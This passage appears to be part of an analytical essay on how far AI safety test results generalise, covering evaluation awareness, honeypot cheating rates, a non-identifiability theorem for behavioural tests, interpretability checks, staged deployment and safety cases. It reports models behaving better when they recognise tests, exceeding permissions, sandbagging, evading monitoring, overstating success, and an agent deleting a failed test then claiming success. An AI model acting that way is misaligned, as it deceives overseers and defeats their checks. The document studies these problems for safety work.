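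Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how easily later training can override values learned from documents. They trained a model on documents about a charter for dispatching trading ships, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 2% of the examples favoured profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%.

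Both models still endorsed the charter in conversation at about the same rate, so asking them about their values would not have revealed the difference. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which standard training corrected a misaligned model's answers in chat but not its actions as an agent.

In this experiment and in the coin game, 2% of the training examples had a large effect because they were the only ones that separated two possible goals. Whether the effect was good or bad depended on which goal those examples favoured. The developer should therefore find the few training examples in which caution conflicted with finishing the task, and check whether training rewarded caution or finishing.

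Baines and colleagues also left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the later examples. The model followed those clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not given the documents about the charter. Another model followed them 37% of the time with the documents and 26% without. The documents helped, but not enough to be relied on. Baines and colleagues tested published methods, and they acknowledge that AI companies may use better ones.

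### The findings under the four accounts

These results are consistent with statistical learning theory. The image classifiers were as accurate on ordinary images as their test scores predicted, and the unexpected results came from distributions that the theory's guarantees do not cover. But the theory also gave no reason to expect that training on advice about dilemmas would make a model less likely to blackmail someone. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues could not have predicted either kind of result. It is the same for any two classifiers in a class that have the same error on old cases, so it cannot show which of two such networks will do better on pixelated images. When old and new conditions are as easy to tell apart as advice conversations and blackmail scenarios, ½d may be close to 1, and the bound then does not rule out any error rate.

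For a Bayesian, the experiments are evidence about how strongly safety on old tasks is connected to safety on new ones, which the developer earlier had to assume. Emergent misalignment shows that the connection can be strong even between distant subjects, while the results of Domingues and colleagues show that it differs between models. Suppose the developer begins with even odds that its agent is safe on old tasks, and even odds that it is safe on new ones. The developer also thinks it equally likely that the agent's behaviour is closely connected across tasks, with a 95% chance that it is safe on both kinds or unsafe on both, and that it is unconnected, which makes that chance 50%. If the agent turns out to be safe on old tasks, the probability that it is safe on new ones is 0.725, well below the 0.9 assumed earlier.

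Popper would have approved of the permeable wall test because it was a severe test of two rival conjectures. Betley and colleagues refuted the bold hypothesis that narrow training changes only narrow behaviour. The model that scored 0.001 seems to refute the opposite one, that narrow training on bad examples always causes broad misalignment. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method may have reached too little of that model's unusual network to have much effect. Popper's rules allow this defence because it makes a testable prediction, that more thorough fine-tuning would misalign the model. A Popperian would still deny that any of these results makes the developer's agent more likely to be safe.

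These experiments give a Humean some of the experience needed to judge how far to trust similarities between tasks. They also show how unreliable custom can be in a new field, since few people would have expected training a model on insecure code to affect its advice about making money. But predicting the next model's behaviour from these results is another induction, which needs its own assumption about how that model resembles the earlier ones.

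### Whether the next model belongs to the series

The developer wants to treat past models as a sample and its own agent as the next draw. If the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested were exchangeable with a ninth, each of the nine would be equally likely to be the most susceptible to emergent misalignment. The ninth would then have a one in nine chance of scoring above 0.565, the highest score among the eight, whatever the distribution of scores.

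The order of the models may matter, however. The two most recent models had the two lowest scores, which would happen by chance once in 28 times. Because this pattern was noticed after the results were known, it is only weak evidence against exchangeability. Models from the same family can also score very differently. Two earlier Qwen models scored 0.236 and 0.197, while the newer one scored 0.001.

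Developers also change their methods in response to what they find. Anthropic altered its safety training after Claude 4 misbehaved, so Claude 4's failures are a poor guide to how often its successors will fail in the same scenarios. If Anthropic chose its new methods by how well they worked in those scenarios, the successors' good results there are also weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Researchers look for striking effects, so published experiments are not a random sample of what models do.

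Some regularities seem to hold across models. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four models to follow individual values, such as those in Anthropic's constitution, and measured how training on each one changed the model's adherence to the others. They then tried to predict these changes from the models before training. Predictions made by comparing the values' written descriptions barely correlated with the results (0.05). Comparing the activity inside a model as it applied the values gave a correlation of 0.45, and the highest possible for a method of this kind was about 0.89.

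The internal relationships between values were similar in all four models, with an average correlation of 0.84. This gives some support for applying lessons from one model to another, although the four came from only two families. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity before narrow training helped predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. A developer could make such measurements on its own agent and so rely less on the agent's resemblance to others. At a correlation of 0.45, though, many individual predictions will be wrong.

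The developer can also build a more suitable series. If the agent uses 20 tools, the developer could train 20 versions, each missing a different tool, and observe how each behaves when it first receives that tool. All 20 versions would share the agent's design, training method and most of its data, and the developer could decide in advance to count every result. If all 20 behaved safely, and the tools were like independent draws from one source, the 95% upper bound on the share of tools that lead to unsafe behavior would be about 14%. The bound would apply to a new tool only if it came from the same source. A twenty-first tool for editing files might qualify if the other 20 also edit files, but a tool for sending payments would not.

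## Models that can recognise a test, 2024 to 2026

The agent in the worked case might behave better when someone tests it, if anything in its input differs between tests and real use. Bread, by contrast, does not become more nourishing when someone tastes a sample. The difference in input could be an invented-sounding customer name, a file system with no old files, or a task that makes misbehaving suspiciously easy. Researchers call a model's ability to pick up on such cues evaluation awareness.

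Evaluation awareness threatens both claim A, that the agent's failure rate is low on fresh tasks from the same pool, and claim B, that the rate is low on tasks from a different distribution. A new tool threatens only claim B. All 3,000 observed runs were tests and none of the 10 million tasks to come will be, so even a familiar task will differ from every observed run in this respect. Being a test is also harder to investigate than the other conditions that might make an agent "saferous", or safe only while they hold. The developer can add the new tool and run 300 more tests, but any run it sets up to check behaviour outside tests is itself a test, so it can only try to remove the cues that reveal this to the agent.

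### What a clean record is worth

A developer who suspects evaluation awareness can no longer treat tests and real tasks as exchangeable. The tests may still be exchangeable with one another, and the 95% upper bound of about 0.1% is still correct, but it applies only to the failure rate in the test environment. If the agent recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, its record is not a severe test of how it behaves in use.

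The agent may recognise only some tests. Suppose it recognises a share r of them, does no harm in those, and never mistakes real use for a test. If its failure rate in use is p, its failure rate in tests is (1 − r)p. An upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate in tests therefore gives an upper bound of 0.1% ÷ (1 − r) on p.

| Share of tests recognised | Upper bound on failure rate in use | Chance that 3,000 tests expose an agent that fails on 1% of real tasks |
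|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | nearly 1 |
| 43% | 0.18% | nearly 1 |
| 90% | 1% | 0.95 |
| 99% | 10% | 0.26 |
| 100% | none | 0 |

Testing therefore remains informative unless the agent recognises tests almost perfectly. But the calculation assumes that the agent recognises tests equally often whether or not they offer a chance to do harm, and a planted temptation probably makes a test easier to spot. If the agent recognises 99% of the tests with a temptation and few others, its overall recognition rate will look modest even though the tests with a temptation reveal little.

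### How often models recognise tests

*'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 told safety researchers it thought they were testing it. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, gives a test-recognition rate of 58% for that model and 22% for the earlier Opus 4.1. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 remarked on tests significantly more often than earlier models had. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the independent evaluator Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

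Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5, so counting mentions is not enough. Anthropic also uses a measure based on the model's internal activity, which cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice the model made. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

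The 43% is not comparable with Apollo's 41.1%, because the tests and definitions differ. Taken literally, Anthropic's definition excludes cases in which a model recognised the test but acted no differently, so recognition may be more common than 43%. In cheema's view, the wording leaves the true prevalence unclear. Another complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic would need to know both to correct its test results.

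### Whether recognition changes what models do

Recognising the test clearly affected the results of some tests of ability. BrowseComp measures how well a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers, so a correct answer in those cases is not evidence of skill at searching.

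The evidence from safety tests is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested models on a honeypot, a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line reduced cheating only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They suggest that a low cheating rate on honeypots may partly reflect the model recognising the test. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader.

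By contrast, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in similar situations in real use. Their paper, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared the decisions agents made when they met a warning, restriction or obstacle during long tasks. Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the evaluation's objective correctly shifted their performance substantially, and naming a wrong objective shifted it substantially in the opposite direction. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning.

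These findings may be compatible, since a line about a benchmark that measures agent behaviour both signals a test and hints at the objective. Together they suggest that the developer should ask what the agent thinks a test measures, as well as whether it recognises one. The agent's 3,000 clean runs understate its safety if it does worse in tests, as those six models did, and overstate it if it behaves like Fable 5.2.

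A disputed result for GPT-6 Astra shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has learned to respect limits or has recognised the test. OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none, and either explanation could account for Astra's result. OpenAI later added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Its tests for covert underperformance are not severe by its own account, since OpenAI acknowledges in the card, as quoted by the AI publication Transformer, that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

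### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines what tests of behaviour could establish even if testers ran them perfectly. The paper defines an evaluation as a finite procedure that can produce only certain histories (sequences of inputs and responses). An alignment hypothesis specifies how the agent would act in every possible history, including ones the evaluation never produces. The evaluation can verify a hypothesis only if every rival hypothesis assigns a different probability to at least one possible set of results.

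An agent is evaluation-aware if its actions depend on a signal it receives, such as the formatting of a prompt, that correlates with the evaluation. This definition does not require the agent to understand that it is in a test. It covers both a brittle agent that relies on a cue that happens to appear in tests and an agent that behaves well for strategic reasons.

The theorem has three assumptions:

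- The evaluator observes behaviour only in a finite set of histories.
- The possible hypotheses include some under which the agent's actions depend on the signal.
- At least two hypotheses agree about everything the evaluation can produce and disagree about something else.

No number of behavioural tests within that evaluation can therefore show which of those two hypotheses is true. The probability of a history is the product of the tester's probabilities for the inputs and the agent's probabilities for the responses, averaged over the signal. The tester's probabilities are the same under both hypotheses, and the third assumption makes the agent's the same too, so both hypotheses give every possible result the same probability.

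The third assumption nearly states the conclusion, and the proof does not need the second. The theorem essentially restates Goodman's riddle in statistical language. Evaluation awareness matters because it could realistically make the third assumption true, even if the tasks in use are identical to those in the tests.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails always mark the bridge in the evaluation, but only half the time in deployment. A robust agent failed in 0.009% of evaluation runs, and an agent that takes risky shortcuts when guardrails are scarce failed in 0.008%. In deployment, the robust agent failed in 0.024% of runs and the other agent in 48.4%.

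A further result limits how far behaviour in tests and in use can differ. The agent can respond to the difference only through information in its input. If I is the amount of that information, measured with natural logarithms, and tests and real tasks are equally common, then:

difference in behaviour ≤ √(2I)

The difference is the largest gap between the two settings in the probability of any kind of action. If a simple cue lets the agent guess correctly 55% of the time whether it is in a test, I is about 0.005, and its harm rates in tests and in use can differ by up to 10 percentage points. Keeping the gap below 0.1 points would require the cue to be right no more than about 50.05% of the time.

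Santos-Grueiro says the theorem does not make testing useless, invalidate benchmarks or imply that a well-behaved model is deceptive. The theorem also gives no probabilities for the hypotheses that fit a clean record, so a developer with good reason to think the bad ones unlikely can still trust the agent.

Santos-Grueiro doubts that a training method's preference for simple solutions provides such a reason, having easily trained a small language model to act differently when its instructions announced an evaluation. This shows that networks can learn such behaviour when trained to, but not how often ordinary training produces it.

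### Answers to questionnaires

Many safety assessments describe a situation in a few sentences and ask a language model what it would do, without observing an agent act. In March 2026 *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* set out two assumptions behind treating these answers as evidence of safety. The first is that the model's answers match what it does as an agent, with tools and surrounding software (its scaffold). The second is that its behaviour in some real situations generalises to the rest, an assumption that evaluation awareness makes doubtful.

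The paper concentrates on the inference from a model's answers to its actions. In one example, a questionnaire asks a model whether it would secretly copy itself after learning that its company will replace it tomorrow. A working agent might find that news in an email among messages about lunch, a fire safety policy and a list of files, and nobody would ask it whether to make a copy. The agent could take thousands of actions, while the questionnaire offers only two answers. The agent also acts over many steps, and each step changes what it sees next. Relying on a questionnaire also requires assuming that the model can predict its own behaviour and will report it accurately.

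Psychologists who measure extraversion with questionnaires face a similar problem, so they check whether people who score highly behave in an extraverted way. The paper calls its reasons preliminary and treats the match between models' answers and their actions as an open empirical question. Its argument shows that inferring actions from answers requires evidence, though the inference may sometimes be sound. The developer avoids this problem because it ran the agent on real tasks, but it should not treat good questionnaire answers as a substitute for testing the agent with the new tool.

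### Tests built from real usage

Developers can respond to evaluation awareness by making tests out of real requests, as OpenAI does when it replays recent conversations with a new model. Longterm Wiki reports that OpenAI's evaluations of this kind found "far lower" rates of awareness than its usual pre-release tests. That supports claim A if the agent treats a replayed task as it would a live one. If the only evidence is that the agent rarely mentions being tested, the developer is inferring that it rarely recognises a test.

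The developer can check this by mixing replayed sessions with live ones from an earlier product and asking the agent, or a separately trained classifier, to tell them apart. But even if exactly half of 3,000 guesses were right, the developer could conclude only, with 95% confidence, that the guesser's accuracy was below about 51.5%. An agent that could tell tests from real use with 51.5% accuracy could still have harm rates that differed by 3 percentage points between the two. The agent might also notice something that the guesser missed.

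A model that can barely tell tests from real use on average can still be dangerous. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) discusses a misaligned model that assumes it may be in a test and misbehaves only when it is sure that it is not. Suppose one real task in 1,000 contains something no test can imitate, and the rest look exactly like tests. The best possible guesser would then be right only 50.05% of the time, but such a model could do harm on 9,000 of the nine million familiar tasks. Brazilek and Ornament propose making real use look more like a test, so that the model is never sure. The developer would still be assuming that real tasks contain no telltale sign, and could ask a red team to look for one.

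### Evidence from a model's internals

Santos-Grueiro's theorem covers only behaviour, so looking inside the model might separate hypotheses that tests cannot. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic searches a model's internal activity for unspoken awareness of a test, then suppresses it and observes what changes. In one such experiment, according to Longterm Wiki, suppression reduced the share of responses that mentioned a test from about 80% to between 0% and 40%, depending on the case, while misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%.

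That result shows the direction and rough size of the effect, which counting recognised tests does not. It suggests that the original zero was partly due to the model recognising the test. However, altering a model's activity can disrupt its behaviour in other ways, so some of the rise may be a side effect. Researchers can estimate how much by suppressing random patterns of the same strength and comparing the results.

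Evidence from inside a model can also show more than whether the model thinks it is being tested. Anthropic found signs that when Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, it represented those actions as transgressive, so knowing the rules better might not have stopped it.

Researchers still have to generalise from the patterns they have identified to everything the agent might use to recognise a test. A pattern that marked awareness in the cases they studied may not do so with a new tool, and the agent may have another way of representing the same thing. Researchers can check the method by training several models to misbehave only outside tests, mixing them with normal models, and seeing whether investigators who do not know which is which can find them. Success would justify some confidence in the method, though a model deliberately trained this way may be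 easier to catch than one that developed the behaviour by accident. Santos-Grueiro recommends using internal evidence but does not think present tools provide robust guarantees.

### Records from gradual deployment

Real use provides observed cases that are not tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study by the research organisation Transluce of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe cases of evading monitoring appeared in about 2% of sessions, as did severe cases of overstating success. One agent deleted a software test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set. If the developer's agent misbehaved at these rates, 10 million tasks would include roughly 200,000 severe cases of each kind.

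The sessions came from a public dataset and Transluce's own work, so they are not a random sample of what coding agents do. The developer could get more relevant evidence from the first stage of a staged release. After 3,000 real tasks with no harmful act detected, the 0.1% bound would apply to use as well as to tests, as long as later tasks came from the same distribution and the monitoring missed nothing. If the monitoring caught only 80% of harmful acts, the bound would be about 0.125%. The developer can estimate what share of harmful acts the monitoring catches by testing it on logs with known harmful acts, as it would check a grader.

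In a staged release, the developer infers how the agent will behave in later use from how it behaved in early use. The agent might distinguish a small, closely watched release from a large one, just as it might distinguish a test from real use. More commonly, later users will give it different work and wider permissions. The developer can compare failure rates between stages, and between sessions with and without visible signs of monitoring. It should also expand the number of users and the agent's permissions separately, to tell which one caused any change. None of this supports claim C, that the agent will not fail in any situation, because some situations may not arise until the agent has more power than it had at any stage.

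### Safety cases

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear industries have long used them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them. "The agent is safe for editing customers' files" would be a claim, and the 3,000 results would be evidence. The argument would have to state why those results support that claim, making the inductive step explicit so that critics can challenge it.

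Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that many safety cases leave such steps incomplete. Some rely on the claim that a system is no worse than a baseline, without establishing that the baseline is safe. At most 10% of the studies connect claims to monitoring after release.

One example of inductive reasoning concerns an updated language model. People have used its two predecessors safely for over a year, and the new version meets or exceeds their scores on safety benchmarks, so the developer infers that it is also safe. Companies reason in similar ways. Anthropic described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. It expected the same of Fable 5 because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Sharing an underlying model is stronger evidence than a matching score, though the software around a model can still change what it does.

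The inference from benchmark scores also requires that a given score correspond to the same level of safety in both versions. Evaluation awareness can make this false. Suppose the old version fails 1% of tests and recognises 20% of them, while the new one fails 0.5% and recognises 90%. If neither fails a test it recognises, they fail 1.25% and 5% of the tests they don't recognise. If those rates carry over to use, the new version will fail four times as often as the old one, despite failing half as many tests.

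The honeypot experiment is a milder, real example. With the line announcing a benchmark, Fable 5.1 cheated about 7.6 times as often as Fable 5.2 (53% against 7%). Without it, Fable 5.1 cheated only about 1.7 times as often (57% against 34%). The newer model cheated less in both cases, but anyone who saw only the results with the announcement would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

The safety record of earlier models may also be less reassuring than it looks. A year of safe use means that nobody detected serious harm that year, and people mostly used those models for work they trusted them to do. In 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Such a revision also weakens any argument for a later model's safety that relies on comparison with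 earlier ones. Small declines in reliability can also accumulate. If each version is 10% more likely to fail than the last, and the tests are too imprecise to detect the change, the tenth successor will fail about 2.6 times as often as the original.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that confidence in such an inference depends on how representative the tests are and how much they cover. The developer could strengthen the inference by claiming only that the new version fails no more often than the old one on the kinds of work the old one did. To support that claim, the developer could measure how often each version recognises the tests, then give both versions to randomly chosen users and compare the failures. The million tasks with the new tool would need a separate argument, because earlier versions never used it.
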